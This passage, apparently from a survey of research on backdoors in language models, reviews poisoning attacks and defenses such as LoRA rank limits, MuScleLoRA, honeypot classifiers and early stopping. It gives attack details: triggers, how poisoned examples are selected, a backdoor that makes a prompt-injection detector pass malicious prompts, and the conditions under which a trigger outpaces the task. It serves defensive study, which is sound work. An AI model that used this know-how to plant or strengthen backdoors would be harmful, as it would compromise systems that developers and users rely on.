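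A model can also learn a backdoor while doing badly at its task. When Wu and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large with adapters on data poisoned with inserted words, its clean accuracy was 70.01% and its ASR was 99.78%. Even if all of its roughly 546 ordinary mistakes were negative reviews labeled positive, the trigger must have caused at least 364 of its 910 attack successes.

Model size had no consistent effect. With LoRA, the attack success rate for inserted words fell from 65.57% on BERT-base to 31.14% on BERT-large and 11.73% on RoBERTa-large. When the trigger was Bible style, the rate rose across the same three models, from 57.24% to 66.67% and 73.03%.

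### MuScleLoRA: scaled inputs and a clean reference

Wu and colleagues concluded that low rank alone was too weak and added two mechanisms to LoRA. They call the result MuScleLoRA (Multi-Scale Low-Rank Adaptation).

The design is based on a frequency analysis, which suggests that BERT learns the trigger faster than the task. A low-frequency rule is one whose output changes slowly as the input changes, while a high-frequency rule depends on finer distinctions. Neural networks tend to learn low-frequency rules sooner. If the trigger is the low-frequency rule, the defense has to help the model learn the task sooner.

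MuScleLoRA provides one by multiplying the numbers inside a LoRA module by fixed factors. With the notation used earlier for LoRA, the module's output becomes

$$h = Wx + B\,(S \odot Ax)$$

where S is a list of scaling factors and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. For BERT-base, S is 1, 4, 8, 12, 16, 20, 24 and 28. An analogy with a wave may help. The function sin(8x) rises and falls eight times as fast as sin(x), but a network that receives 8x as its input only has to learn the slower sine. Scaling up the input can make a detailed rule easier to learn in the same way. Only the module near the end of the network, at the penultimate linear layer, gets the factors, and the other LoRA modules are ordinary ones.

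The other mechanism requires a small set of trusted examples, 96 for BERT and RoBERTa and 128 for the larger models. At each step, the program computes the gradient g on a batch of untrusted data and the gradient g_c on a batch of trusted data. It then replaces g with a vector that points along g_c:

$$g_a = \frac{|g\cdot g_c|}{\lVert g_c\rVert^2}\,g_c, \qquad \hat g = (1-\mu)\,g_a + \mu\,g$$

A few dozen examples may not be enough to learn the task well, so the final gradient ĝ also includes a share μ of the original gradient. This share starts at 0 and grows linearly during training to a maximum of 0.1 for BERT and RoBERTa.

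For example, suppose the trusted gradient is (1, 0) and the untrusted one is (3, 4). The aligned gradient is (3, 0), which drops the component of 4. Setting μ to 0.1 restores a tenth of that component, so ĝ is (3, 0.4). If the untrusted gradient were (−3, 4), opposing the trusted one along the first axis, the absolute value in the formula would still make the aligned gradient (3, 0), so training would still move the model in the direction set by the trusted examples.

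### What each part of MuScleLoRA contributes

Wu and colleagues tested the parts separately on BERT-base. On SST-2 they found:

| Training method | Clean accuracy across the attacks | ASR: words | ASR: sentence | ASR: syntax | ASR: style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning with gradient alignment | 90.1–91.4% | 90.13% | 100% | 86.40% | 70.61% |
| LoRA | 88.6–89.1% | 65.57% | 96.16% | 52.96% | 57.24% |
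| LoRA with scaling | 86.9–87.8% | 42.76% | 75.22% | 37.39% | 54.17% |
| LoRA with gradient alignment | 80.6–83.2% | 24.89% | 20.06% | 38.92% | 45.83% |
| LoRA with both (MuScleLoRA) | 86.5–87.8% | 12.94% | 18.97% | 25.11% | 33.22% |

Gradient alignment did little for full fine-tuning, perhaps because a model that can change all its weights can learn the trigger from even a tenth of the original gradient. With LoRA, it made the largest difference against inserted words and sentences, but clean accuracy fell to between 81% and 83%. Scaling recovered much of the lost accuracy and lowered the ASR further.

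Scaling was much less useful against backdoors on AG News. LoRA with scaling had an ASR of 99.94% for the inserted sentence and 97.54% for the syntax trigger, almost as high as plain LoRA. LoRA with gradient alignment lowered these to 4.07% and 8.18%, so most of the protection came from the trusted examples. Adding scaling to that combination improved clean accuracy by a few points but raised the syntax trigger's ASR to 17.02%.

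On SST-2, the full method brought the ASR of every trigger except Bible style close to that of an unpoisoned BERT, so there may be little backdoor left in those cases. Clean accuracy was 3.5 to 4.7 points lower than with undefended fine-tuning. For the inserted-word attack, the model made 86 more mistakes on the ordinary test sentences. On the HSOL tweets, clean accuracy fell by between five and eight points.

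The trusted examples don't have to come from the same dataset. When Wu and colleagues used longer film reviews from IMDB instead, the ASRs on BERT-base rose by less than two points for inserted sentences and style, and by about two points for words and syntax. BERT-large was more sensitive to the change, and its ASR for the syntax trigger rose from 17.54% to 30.15%.

### Is Llama 2 learning from the poisoned data at all?

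MuScleLoRA's results look better on Llama 2 7B than on BERT. The attack success rate was 10.64% when the trigger was inserted words, 13.92% for an inserted sentence, 26.86% for syntax and 39.03% for Bible style. Clean accuracy stayed at about 94–95%, no more than 1.7 points below undefended training.

But Wu and colleagues set the maximum value of μ to 0 for their larger models. With μ at 0 throughout, every gradient passed to the optimizer points in the direction of the trusted gradient, and the large poisoned dataset affects only the length of the gradient passed. In effect, Llama 2 learned the task from 128 trusted sentences.

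A model trained this way is unlikely to learn the trigger, so the remaining ASRs are probably ordinary mistakes and side effects of the paraphrasing. Indeed, the 26.86% ASR for syntax is close to the error rate of an unpoisoned BERT. Wu and colleagues instead suggest that the Bible-style backdoor survives better because it is a higher-frequency rule. Testing an unpoisoned Llama 2 on the same paraphrases could show which explanation is right.

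The experiments lack an obvious comparison with a Llama 2 trained with LoRA on only the 128 trusted sentences. If that model did as well as MuScleLoRA, a defender could discard the untrusted dataset. MuScleLoRA would still be useful for tasks that a few dozen examples can't teach, but that many are probably enough for a model of this size to learn to classify sentiment in film reviews.

### Why low rank might favor the task

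There is also a theoretical argument that LoRA should resist backdoors better than full fine-tuning but do worse against untargeted poisoning, which aims only to lower the model's general accuracy. The argument uses the neural tangent kernel, which measures how strongly a training step on one example changes the model's output on another.

Take a single layer with input x, and let u(x) be the gradient of the model's output with respect to the layer's output. A training step on an example x′ changes the output on x in proportion to the kernel K(x, x′). For full fine-tuning and for LoRA at the start of training, it is

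$$K_{\text{full}} = \big(u(x)\cdot u(x')\big)\,\big(x\cdot x'\big)$$

$$K_{\text{LoRA}} = \big(u(x)\cdot u(x')\big)\,\big(Ax\cdot Ax'\big)$$

The difference comes from LoRA's usual starting point, where A is random and B is zero. While B is zero, the gradient for A is also zero, so only B changes, and its input is Ax instead of x. At rank 8 in BERT-base, A compresses the 768 numbers in x into eight.

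Compression makes unrelated inputs look more alike. If x and x′ are perpendicular, full fine-tuning of this layer on one doesn't change its output for the other. After a random compression to r numbers, the cosine between them (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones) is typically about 1/√r in size, or 0.35 at rank 8 and 0.18 at rank 32. A training step that links "cf" to the positive label therefore also disturbs the output on sentences without "cf". If 10% of the data is poisoned, clean examples outnumber poisoned ones by nine to one, and training on them counteracts this disturbance.

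The same spillover helps an attacker who only wants to damage the model. In low-rank training, a wrong label on one sentence also affects unrelated sentences, whereas full fine-tuning has more room to fit the error without affecting other sentences. So a developer who chooses a very low rank to keep out backdoors might make ordinary label errors more harmful.

The initialization of A mostly affects how fast the model learns. If the entries of A have variance v and LoRA has rank r, the average of Ax·Ax′ is rv times x·x′. With v = 1/768 and rank 8, LoRA's kernel is on average 96 times smaller than the kernel for full fine-tuning. At the same learning rate, LoRA would learn both the task and the trigger far more slowly. Developers often compensate with a higher learning rate or a constant multiplier on BA, which removes the part of the protection that comes from slower learning.

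The calculation needs strong assumptions. It treats the kernel as constant during training, which is true only in the limit of an infinitely wide network. The comparison also assumes that the two methods differ in only one layer and that the LoRA update stays small. Once B has grown, A also starts to learn and can turn toward the trigger.

Real models also have LoRA in many layers, each with its own random A. If 24 modules of rank 8 contributed equally and independently, the typical overlap would fall from 0.35 to 1/√192, or 0.07, and much of the spillover would average out. This partly supports Zhu and colleagues' objection to LoRA, that its updates are small individually but not together.

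As the theory predicts, LoRA had a lower ASR than full fine-tuning in all four attacks that Wu and colleagues ran on BERT and SST-2. But the theory ranks LoRA above full fine-tuning without guaranteeing that LoRA is safe, and on AG News the sentence trigger had an ASR of 100% with both. The Bible-style attack on Llama 2 fits the theory less well. Rank 2 should cause a great deal of spillover in each module, yet the ASR fell only from 98.58% to 93.86%. The number of modules might explain this, or the update may have grown too large for the kernel to describe.

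The theory also explains little about which triggers survive. The fixed sentence may have done so well because it adds the same several words to every poisoned example, so training has many chances to find a direction that separates those examples from clean text. A syntactic paraphrase changes more of the text, but differently in each example.

### What happens when only the rank changes

LoRA and full fine-tuning differ in many ways, so training LoRA at several ranks on the same poisoned data is a more direct test. Lelle (2026) did this in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* with Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small language model. The task was to classify user prompts as harmless or as prompt injections, which are attempts to slip unauthorized instructions to an AI system. The attacker wanted the model to classify a malicious prompt as harmless when it started with the trigger phrase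 "per RFC 8472 section 3.2".

Lelle added 25 poisoned examples to a training set of 546 clean ones. Averaged over three runs, the ASR was 52.8% at rank 8 and 100% at ranks 16 and 32. Clean accuracy stayed between 95.4% and 96.6%. A model trained without poison had an ASR of 1.7%, so nearly all of the 52.8% came from the backdoor.

This is good evidence that rank can affect the trigger without affecting the task. The protection at rank 8 was small, though, when measured by how many more poisoned examples the attacker needed. Lelle also varied the number of poisoned examples at rank 16 and found an average ASR of 45.6% with 18 examples and 56.1% with 19. The ASR with 25 examples at rank 8 falls between those two, so the attacker needed only six or seven more poisoned examples to make up for halving the rank.

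In Lelle's scenario, the attacker trains and publishes the LoRA weights, which gives the attacker more control than limited fitting assumes. But the experiments used only ordinary training on poisoned data, for 200 steps at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, so the results should also apply to a victim who trains on the same data. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) deals with a different case, in which the downloaded model already contains a backdoor and LoRA fails to remove it.

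*Poison with Style* (2026) reports the same trend for a model backdoored to write code with security vulnerabilities when the prompt contains code in a particular style. The attack success rate rose with LoRA rank across ranks 4, 8, 16 and 32. The paper attributes this to LoRA approximating full fine-tuning more closely as the rank grows.

Any safe rank probably depends on the model as well as the data. When Lelle repeated the attack on the 7B version of Qwen 2.5, five poisoned examples produced a success rate of 58%, compared with zero on the 1.5B version. With 15 examples, the success rate on the larger model was close to its maximum. A developer who finds a rank that works on a small model therefore can't assume it will protect a larger one.

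## Does a model learn the task before it learns the trigger?

Pretrained language models sometimes learn the task before the trigger, but the order isn't fixed. Zhu and colleagues found that RoBERTa's clean accuracy rose before the attack success rate (ASR), and they describe this as a strict sequence of two stages. Other researchers found that image classifiers learn the trigger first, and an analysis of BERT suggests that BERT does too.

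Limiting how closely a model fits its data works as a defense only if there is a period in training when the model has learned the task but not the trigger. If the model learns the trigger first, a developer who stops training early gets a model that has a working backdoor and is still bad at its task.

### Evidence that the task comes first

Zhu and colleagues argue that during the early part of training, which they call the moderate-fitting stage, the model mainly learns patterns that most of the training examples share. They argue that it also learns the trigger in a later "overfitting stage".

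Researchers trained RoBERTa-base on SST-2 with inserted words as the trigger and measured clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) at regular intervals. They trained only LoRA weights, which were generated through a bottleneck of width 256 in one run and 1 in the other. At width 256, both measures ended up high, but clean accuracy rose first. At width 1, both fluctuated for a while, then clean accuracy rose and ASR stayed low.

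They also mapped the model's internal representations of sentences using t-SNE, a method that draws complicated data in two dimensions and tries to keep similar items close together. Early in the run at width 256, positive and negative sentences formed mostly separate groups. Negative sentences with an inserted trigger lay almost on top of the ordinary negative ones, so the trigger had little effect on the model. Later in training, the triggered sentences had split off into four clusters, one for each trigger word. At width 1, the later map still resembled the early map at width 256.

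These curves cover one dataset and the type of trigger that limited fitting handles best. The earlier results for full fine-tuning with an inserted sentence as the trigger suggest a much shorter safe period. A second epoch raised clean accuracy by only about two points but raised the ASR from 35% to 87%. The model learned most of the task first, but the backdoor was nearly complete by the time it had learned the rest.

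### Image classifiers that learn the trigger first

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) found that image classifiers learned the trigger before the task. They poisoned 10% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and trained a network from scratch on the resulting dataset. They did this for each of nine attacks, tracking the average loss separately for clean and poisoned images.

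In the first few epochs, the loss on poisoned images fell much faster than the loss on clean images under all nine attacks. It was almost zero after two epochs under six of them. It also fell faster when more of the data was poisoned.

Their explanation is that an ordinary dataset contains some difficult examples, which take many epochs to learn, whereas every poisoned example contains the same easy clue. They argue that an attacker has little choice but to use an easy trigger, because one that is hard to learn would fail or require many more poisoned examples. This is a good reason to expect triggers to be easy, but not necessarily easier than the task, which may also be easy for a pretrained model to learn.

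Li and colleagues built a defense on their finding. For the first 20 of 100 epochs, the program reverses the training step for any example whose loss falls below 0.5, which pushes the loss back up. Poisoned examples tend to fall below 0.5 anyway because the network learns them quickly. The program then flags the 1% of examples with the lowest loss and trains the network to unlearn them for the remaining epochs.

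Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, this lowered the average ASR from 97.73% to 7.69% without reducing average clean accuracy. The defense could hardly have worked so well unless the network had learned many poisoned examples unusually early. But when Li and colleagues left out the loss limit, low loss at epoch 20 was a poor indicator of poisoning, because the network had by then learned many clean images well too.

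They note that an earlier study, in which networks were more accurate on clean examples early in training, tested only BadNets, a simple attack that adds a small patch to the image. That can't fully explain the disagreement, because BadNets was also one of their nine attacks, and the network learned it faster than the clean images.

### Is a trigger a simpler rule than the task?

There is also evidence that language models learn the trigger before the task. Wu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gu and colleagues in which the loss on backdoor examples converged faster than the loss on clean ones. To explain this result, Wu and colleagues used a Fourier analysis that separates the broad patterns in BERT-base's outputs from the fine detail. MuScleLoRA is based on this analysis.

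One can picture all possible inputs as points on a map, with similar texts close together and the model's output as the height of the land. Broad slopes are the low-frequency part of the output, and small bumps are the high-frequency part. The filtering method that Wu and colleagues used separates the two by averaging the output at each point with the outputs nearby. The average preserves the slopes, and subtracting it from the original output leaves the bumps.

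They trained BERT on SST-2 with inserted words and then with an inserted sentence, and applied the method separately to clean and triggered inputs. If y stands for the model's outputs, the low-frequency and high-frequency ratios are

$$\text{LFR} = \frac{\lVert y^{\text{low}}\rVert}{\lVert y\rVert}, \qquad \text{HFR} = \frac{\lVert y^{\text{high}}\rVert}{\lVert y\rVert}$$

On triggered inputs, the low-frequency ratio stayed near 1 throughout training, and the high-frequency ratio was typically about a hundred times smaller than on clean inputs. On clean inputs, the high-frequency ratio grew as BERT learned finer distinctions. Neural networks tend to learn low-frequency rules first, so Wu and colleagues conclude that BERT should learn the trigger before the task.

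The analysis defines the backdoor in a way that almost guarantees a low frequency. It covers only inputs that contain the trigger, and these all have the same target label, so the output doesn't vary. The harder part of a backdoor is telling triggered sentences from ordinary ones. Adding "cf" to a negative review barely changes the input, yet the output has to switch from negative to positive. A sudden change in output between similar inputs is high-frequency, so the backdoor might not look simple if the analysis covered triggered and ordinary inputs together.

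Their measurements of speed are more convincing. They computed how far the low-frequency part of BERT's outputs was from the correct answers t, relative to the size of those answers:

$$\text{re}^{\text{low}} = \frac{\lVert y^{\text{low}} - t^{\text{low}}\rVert}{\lVert t^{\text{low}}\rVert}$$

This error fell gradually for clean inputs, but for triggered inputs, where the "correct" answer is the attacker's label, it fluctuated at first and then dropped quickly to a small value. So BERT finished learning the trigger before it finished learning the task. Given the initial fluctuation, there may still have been a short period when BERT had learned much of the task but not the trigger.

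### The lower layers learn the trigger easily

A language model's lower layers mostly represent words, phrases and grammar, while its higher layers represent more of the meaning. Tang, Yuan and colleagues (2023) tested how much information about the trigger and the task each layer contains in *Setting the Trap*. They froze RoBERTa-base and trained a small classifier on the output of one layer at a time, using SST-2 with 5% of the examples poisoned. The trigger was either the word "bb" or a biblical writing style.

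Using the output of layer 1 or layer 4, the small classifier fitted the examples poisoned with "bb" in about 300 steps, when its loss on clean examples was still much higher. A t-SNE map for layer 1 clearly separated poisoned sentences from clean ones, but positive and negative sentences were hard to tell apart.

Tang and colleagues used this difference to build a defense they call a honeypot:

1. Attach a small classifier, the honeypot, to the output of RoBERTa's first layer and train it alone for one epoch.
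2. Give extra weight to examples that the honeypot already classifies confidently. If it assigns probability p to an example's label, the method multiplies the usual gradient by √p. An example with p = 0.81 then has a weight of 0.9, and one with p = 0.04 has a weight of 0.2.
3. Train the main classifier, but skip any example on which the honeypot's loss is less than a tenth of the main classifier's recent average loss. Most of these should be poisoned.
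4. Remove the honeypot when training ends.

On RoBERTa-base and SST-2, this reduced the ASR to 6.56% for inserted words, 7.71% for an inserted sentence, 20.87% for Bible style and 22.90% for syntax. Clean accuracy was between 92% and 94%. Tang and colleagues also ran the moderate-fitting defense, which left ASRs of 16.35%, 52.15%, 60.52% and 59.11% for the same four triggers. All four are higher than the best results Zhu and colleagues reported for their own method, perhaps because Tang and colleagues used a software library's default settings instead of tuning them for each attack.

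The honeypot only works if it learns the trigger before the main classifier starts training. When Tang and colleagues trained the honeypot alone on SST-2, the main classifier's attack success rate (ASR) was 100% after 200 steps of honeypot training and 8.64% after 400. Moving the honeypot from layer 4 up to layer 6 weakened the defense and raised the ASR.

Tang and colleagues agree with Zhu and colleagues that pretrained language models learn the task first. They suggest that the top layers already contain so much information about meaning that the task is easier to learn than the trigger. A classifier that sees only layer 1 has little of this information and can hardly learn the task early, so this result doesn't show that RoBERTa as a whole learns the trigger first.

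To support this, they tried Li and colleagues' defense on RoBERTa. It worked badly, with attack success rates between 67% and 91%. Of the 1% of examples that the method flagged, only 2.1% to 15.6% were poisoned.

Much of this test is uninformative because two of the three loss limits are too high for the data. Tang and colleagues tried limits of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, but all their text datasets have two labels, and a model that guesses between two labels has a loss of about 0.69. A limit of 1.0 or 1.5 therefore pushes the model to do worse than guessing. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, guessing gives a loss of about 2.30, so a model can learn a lot before it reaches any of these limits.

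The results for a limit of 0.5 are more useful. The share of flagged examples that were poisoned was 2.1% after one epoch, 11.7% after five and 13.5% after ten. If 5% of the training data was poisoned, as in most of their experiments, about 5% of randomly flagged examples would have been poisoned. Poisoned examples were therefore underrepresented among the easiest examples after one epoch and overrepresented after five. A model that has learned the task but not the trigger would produce this pattern, because it would have a high loss on a negative review labeled positive.

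Jiang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Token Unlearning*, looked even lower in the model, at the word embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent each token (a word or part of a word) at the input. They trained BERT on SST-2 with 10% of the data poisoned, once adjusting all the parameters and once adjusting only the embeddings. In both runs, the embeddings of trigger tokens changed more than those of other tokens. For inserted words, the gap was almost 0.1 when only the embeddings could change and about 0.01 when all the parameters could.

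Jiang and colleagues take the gap as a sign that the model learns the backdoor faster, but it may also reflect how often the tokens occur. Training changes an embedding mainly when its token appears in the data, and a trigger word appears in far more sentences than most of the 30,522 tokens in BERT's vocabulary. Their tests show that the number of inserted tokens affects the size of the change. The gap is smaller under full training, which suggests that much of the learning in that case happens elsewhere in the model, so the embeddings are a poor guide to the order in which the whole model learns.

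### Why repetition matters

*Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats a backdoor as a form of memorization. Earlier researchers mostly studied whether a model had memorized an entire training example, such as a paragraph with someone's address. A backdoored model memorizes one element that many examples share, which may be a word, a sentence, a grammatical structure or a style.

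They argue that such an element has to be repeated often for the attack to work, and offer a theorem in support. Let N_e be the number of training examples that contain the trigger, R̂ the model's average error on those examples, and R its expected error on new triggered inputs, where an "error" means failing to give the attacker's label. If training can produce d different models, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

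$$R < \hat R + \sqrt{\frac{\ln d + \ln(1/\delta)}{2N_e}}$$

More repetitions increase N_e and shrink the square root, so a model that fits the poisoned examples should also respond to the trigger in new text.

For a real language model, the bound is too loose to predict anything. BERT-base has about 110 million parameters. If each is a 32-bit number, ln d is about 2.4 billion, and with 625 poisoned examples the square root is roughly 1,400, while the error in this formula can't exceed 1. The theorem also doesn't show whether the model learns the task or the trigger first, because limited fitting works by keeping R̂ high and the theorem doesn't predict how quickly R̂ falls.

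Their experiment is better evidence. They planted between 1 and 625 poisoned examples among the 6,920 in SST-2 and trained BERT on them all, with inserted words as the trigger in one series and an inserted sentence in another. The ASR rose with the number of poisoned examples and stayed below 50% with 25 or fewer. Wang and colleagues count anything below 50% as a failed attack, which is lenient, since an unpoisoned BERT has an ASR of only about 10% for inserted words.

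Repetition helps a model learn the task as well. When Wang and colleagues searched the HSOL tweets for repeated words that could act as triggers, their method also flagged three slurs that no attacker had planted. The slurs were common and strongly associated with the label "offensive". Linking a slur to "offensive" is much the same kind of rule as linking "cf" to "positive", and the model may first learn whichever is more common. This fits Zhu and colleagues' account, but it also means an attacker could make the model learn the trigger before the task by making the trigger common enough or easy enough to detect.

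### A toy model of the race

A simple calculation illustrates how frequency and strength might compete. It is an illustration and doesn't describe any of the experiments above.

Suppose a model learns two features independently, one for the task and one for the trigger. A feature of strength s appears in a share f of the training examples. The model multiplies it by a weight w, which starts at zero, and training tries to bring the output ws to 1 by minimizing the squared error ½(ws − 1)². Each step of gradient descent at learning rate η then changes w by ηfs(1 − ws). The learned share of the feature is ws, so it grows by ηfs²(1 − ws) per step. After T small steps,

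$$\text{learned share} = 1 - e^{-\eta f s^2 T}$$

A feature's strength counts twice because a stronger feature produces a larger gradient and also makes each change in the weight affect the output more.

If the task feature appears in every example with a strength of 1 and training runs until ηT = 3, the exponent for the task is 3 and the model has learned 95% of the task. The table shows how much of various triggers the model has learned by that point and after ten times as many steps.

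| Share of examples with the trigger | Trigger's s² relative to the task's | Trigger learned when the task is at 95% | Trigger learned after ten times as many steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 26% | 95% |
| 10% | 10 | 95% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 1 | 3% | 26% |
| 1% | 10 | 26% | 95% |

An equally strong trigger in 10% of the examples leaves a safe period, which ends if training continues too long. If s² is ten times larger, the model learns the trigger exactly as fast as the task, so there is no safe period.

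The defense can fail well before that. Suppose a developer needs the model to learn 95% of the task and can tolerate it learning at most 50% of the trigger. A trigger in 10% of the examples then defeats the defense once its s² is about 2.3 times the task's. If the trigger is in only 1% of the examples, its s² would have to be about 23 times the task's.

The formula also shows what a lower learning rate can achieve. Let k be the trigger's value of fs² divided by the task's. When the model has learned a share u of the task, it has learned this share of the trigger:

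$$1-(1-u)^k$$

In this model, the learning rate and the number of steps affect only how far training gets, not which feature is learned first.

The four clusters on Zhu and colleagues' t-SNE map may mean that RoBERTa learned each of the four trigger words as a separate rule. If each poisoned sentence contained just one of these words, each word appeared in only about 2.5% of the examples. By the same calculation, a separately learned trigger at that frequency would be about 7% learned when the task is 95% learned, compared with 26% for an equally strong fixed sentence in all the poisoned examples. This may partly explain why limited fitting works better against inserted words than against an inserted sentence, but that is a guess, which a test with a single trigger word could check.

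The toy model leaves out a lot. Real tasks consist of many features, some of which a language model learns late or never. A pretrained model also starts with useful features that a network trained from scratch has to build, so a feature's strength depends on the model as well as the data. And many developers train with Adam, which scales each step according to the size of recent gradients and can make the model learn rare features faster than plain gradient descent would.

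Perhaps the most serious omission is that the task and the trigger interfere with each other. A poisoned example is often a negative review labeled positive, so the trigger has to outweigh everything the model has learned about negative language before the prediction changes, which delays the backdoor. But once the model classifies most clean examples confidently, they contribute little to the gradient, while the poisoned examples it still gets wrong contribute much more. The model could then learn the trigger quickly, which would fit the sentence trigger's sudden jump in ASR between one and two epochs.

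### Can both findings be right?

Zhu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from Wu and colleagues, although both groups used the SST-2 dataset, the same four trigger words, and pretrained models. Trigger strength therefore can't explain this disagreement, and pretraining could explain it only if the difference between RoBERTa's pretraining and BERT's mattered. The groups' training methods also differed, since Zhu and colleagues' curves come from LoRA with a bottleneck.

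The choice of measure may explain much of the difference between the studies' results. Zhu and colleagues tracked accuracy and ASR, which count how many predictions are right or wrong. Wu and colleagues tracked how close the outputs were to their targets, and Gu and colleagues tracked loss. A model can reach 90% accuracy while its loss on clean examples is still well above zero, because some reviews are ambiguous and confident mistakes add a lot to the loss. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 5% in 8% of reviews, those reviews alone add 0.24 to the average loss. The loss on poisoned examples can fall almost to zero because the trigger always predicts the target label.

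A model might have a clean accuracy of 88% and an ASR of 20%. A few hundred steps later, it might have a clean accuracy of 91% and an ASR of 99%, with its clean loss still slowly falling and almost no loss on the poisoned examples. This model learned the task first if judged by its predictions, but the trigger first if judged by which loss settled first. This explanation is conjecture, but it would be easy to test by recording clean accuracy, ASR and both losses every few steps in the same run. Accuracy and ASR matter more to a defender because they determine whether there is a good point to stop training.

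The same argument can't easily explain the results for image classifiers. Li and colleagues' network had a loss near zero on the poisoned images after two epochs, so it was already giving nearly all of them the attacker's label. A network trained from scratch is unlikely to have learned CIFAR-10 well by then.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that pretraining and learning rate explain why their results differ from Li and colleagues'. They took a VGG16 model pretrained on a large collection of photographs and trained it on poisoned CIFAR-10 images. With a small patch as the trigger and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴, clean accuracy was high and the ASR low for the first few epochs, so an image classifier can also learn the task first. But the network's design, pretraining and learning rate all differed from Li and colleagues' setup, so we can't tell from this comparison which of them mattered.

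When a model learns the task before the trigger, pretraining is a plausible cause. Tänzer and colleagues found that BERT's training had a plateau during which the model did not learn the wrong labels, but only if it had been pretrained. This is only indirect support, because those labels were random errors, which are harder to learn than a trigger.

The learning rate might matter mainly because it affects whether researchers can see the safe period. Zhu and colleagues also trained VGG16 at 1 × 10⁻², a rate 20 times higher, and measured the results once per epoch. The toy model implies that a safe period lasting four epochs at the lower rate would last a fifth of an epoch at the higher one, too short for those measurements to detect. Large steps could also change what a real network learns first. Measuring several times within each epoch would help separate the two explanations.

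Models learn the backdoor faster when more of the training data is poisoned, in both images and text. Even with a bottleneck of 1, Zhu and colleagues' attack success rate for inserted words rose from 10.20% to 14.47% as the poison ratio increased from 2.5% to 12.5%. For syntactic triggers, it rose much faster, by about 24 points between ratios of 10% and 20%. But the poison ratio alone doesn't explain why the two groups disagree, because Li and colleagues used 10%, and Zhu and colleagues found that text models learned the task first at similar ratios.

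It might be better to compare the number of poisoned examples with the number of examples in each class. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size, so at a poison ratio of 10% the trigger is as common as each class. SST-2 has two classes of similar size, so at the same ratio the trigger is about a fifth as common as either. If this comparison is the right one, the model would learn the task further ahead of the trigger on SST-2 than on CIFAR-10. None of these experiments varied only the number of classes, so this too is conjecture.

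There is better evidence that the type of trigger matters. In Zhu and colleagues' VGG16 tests, limited fitting gave some protection against a patch trigger but seemingly none against a blended pattern. Their RoBERTa model also learned a syntactic trigger more readily than inserted words at the same poison ratio, although part of that gap comes from the paraphrasing. Li and colleagues report that networks learn stronger attacks faster, but they measure strength by attack success rate, which is bound to be related to learning speed. It would be more useful to test whether the speed of learning can be predicted from the trigger alone.

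## Do the results carry over to instruction tuning?

Fewer epochs and a lower learning rate can also weaken a backdoor in a model trained to follow instructions. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) cut an attack's success rate from 92.8% to 21.4% by stopping after two epochs instead of ten. But their attack only changed how the model classified text, much like the attacks on film reviews. Later experiments on larger models trained for only one to three epochs and still produced strong backdoors.

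### What is different about instruction tuning

In instruction tuning, a model trains on many tasks at once, which may include translation, summarization and detecting abusive comments, each written as an instruction with an answer. An attacker who can poison only a few of these tasks may still want the trigger to work on the others, and on tasks that aren't in the training data. This is harder than poisoning a film-review classifier, because the model has to learn to respond to the trigger across tasks instead of linking it to one label in one dataset.

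The answers can also be free text, so an attacker might make the model add a malicious link or comply with a request it would normally refuse. This makes the attack success rate (ASR) easier to interpret, since an unpoisoned model would almost never produce the attacker's link. Clean accuracy becomes harder to interpret, because a model can do well on its training tasks while losing other abilities.

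Finally, the models used in instruction tuning are usually larger and can often do the tasks fairly well before fine-tuning starts. They need fewer epochs, so a defender has less training to cut.

### The James Bond attack

Wan and colleagues trained Tk-Instruct models, which are versions of the language model T5 tuned on tasks with written instructions. The models had 770 million to 11 billion parameters. The main experiment used ten datasets, five for sentiment analysis and five for detecting toxic text, with about 500 examples from each. Wan and colleagues planted poisoned examples in three of the sentiment datasets and two of the toxicity datasets, then trained for ten epochs at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵.

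The attacker wanted the model to treat any text that mentions "James Bond" as positive, which in toxicity detection means harmless. To measure how well the attack worked, Wan and colleagues took negative examples from thirteen datasets the model had never seen, replaced the names in them with "James Bond", and counted how often the model called the text positive. Four of the datasets contained opinions on things like products and food. The other nine were for detecting hate speech, identity attacks and similar content in comments.

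They also chose the poisoned examples carefully. Consider a simple classifier that adds up one weight for each word or phrase in a text. Let x_T be the number of times the trigger appears, w_T its weight, and p the probability the classifier gives to "positive". If the example's label is "positive", the gradient of the loss for the trigger's weight is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_T} = -x_T\,(1-p)$$

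A text that mentions James Bond three times and looks 90% likely to be negative has a gradient of −2.7. One that mentions him once and already looks 60% likely to be positive has a gradient of −0.4, so it changes the trigger's weight about a seventh as much. Wan and colleagues therefore searched for texts with many mentions and a low p, which they estimated with an instruction-tuned model. They ranked the texts by

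$$\phi(x) = \mathrm{Norm}(x_T) - \mathrm{Norm}(p)$$

where Norm rescales each quantity to run from 0 to 1. For dirty-label poisoning, in which the labels are wrong, this produced strongly negative texts that they labeled positive.

Selecting the poisoned examples mainly helped the backdoor spread. In a separate comparison with 100 poisoned examples, randomly chosen ones had a higher ASR than selected ones on the unseen sentiment datasets (83.8% against 69.2%) but a lower ASR on the unseen toxicity datasets (37.7% against 70.7%).

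The attack also worked when the trigger was the insult "this talentless actor" instead of a neutral name, so the model learned to treat the phrase as praise.

### Two epochs instead of ten

Wan and colleagues tested limited fitting on the model with three billion parameters and 100 dirty-label examples, or about 2% of the training data:

| Epochs | Learning rate | Epochs × rate | ASR on unseen tasks | Validation accuracy |
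|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 100 × 10⁻⁶ | 92.8% | – |
| 2 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 20 × 10⁻⁶ | 21.4% | 4.5% lower |
| 10 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 10 × 10⁻⁶ | 29.9% | 8.0% lower |

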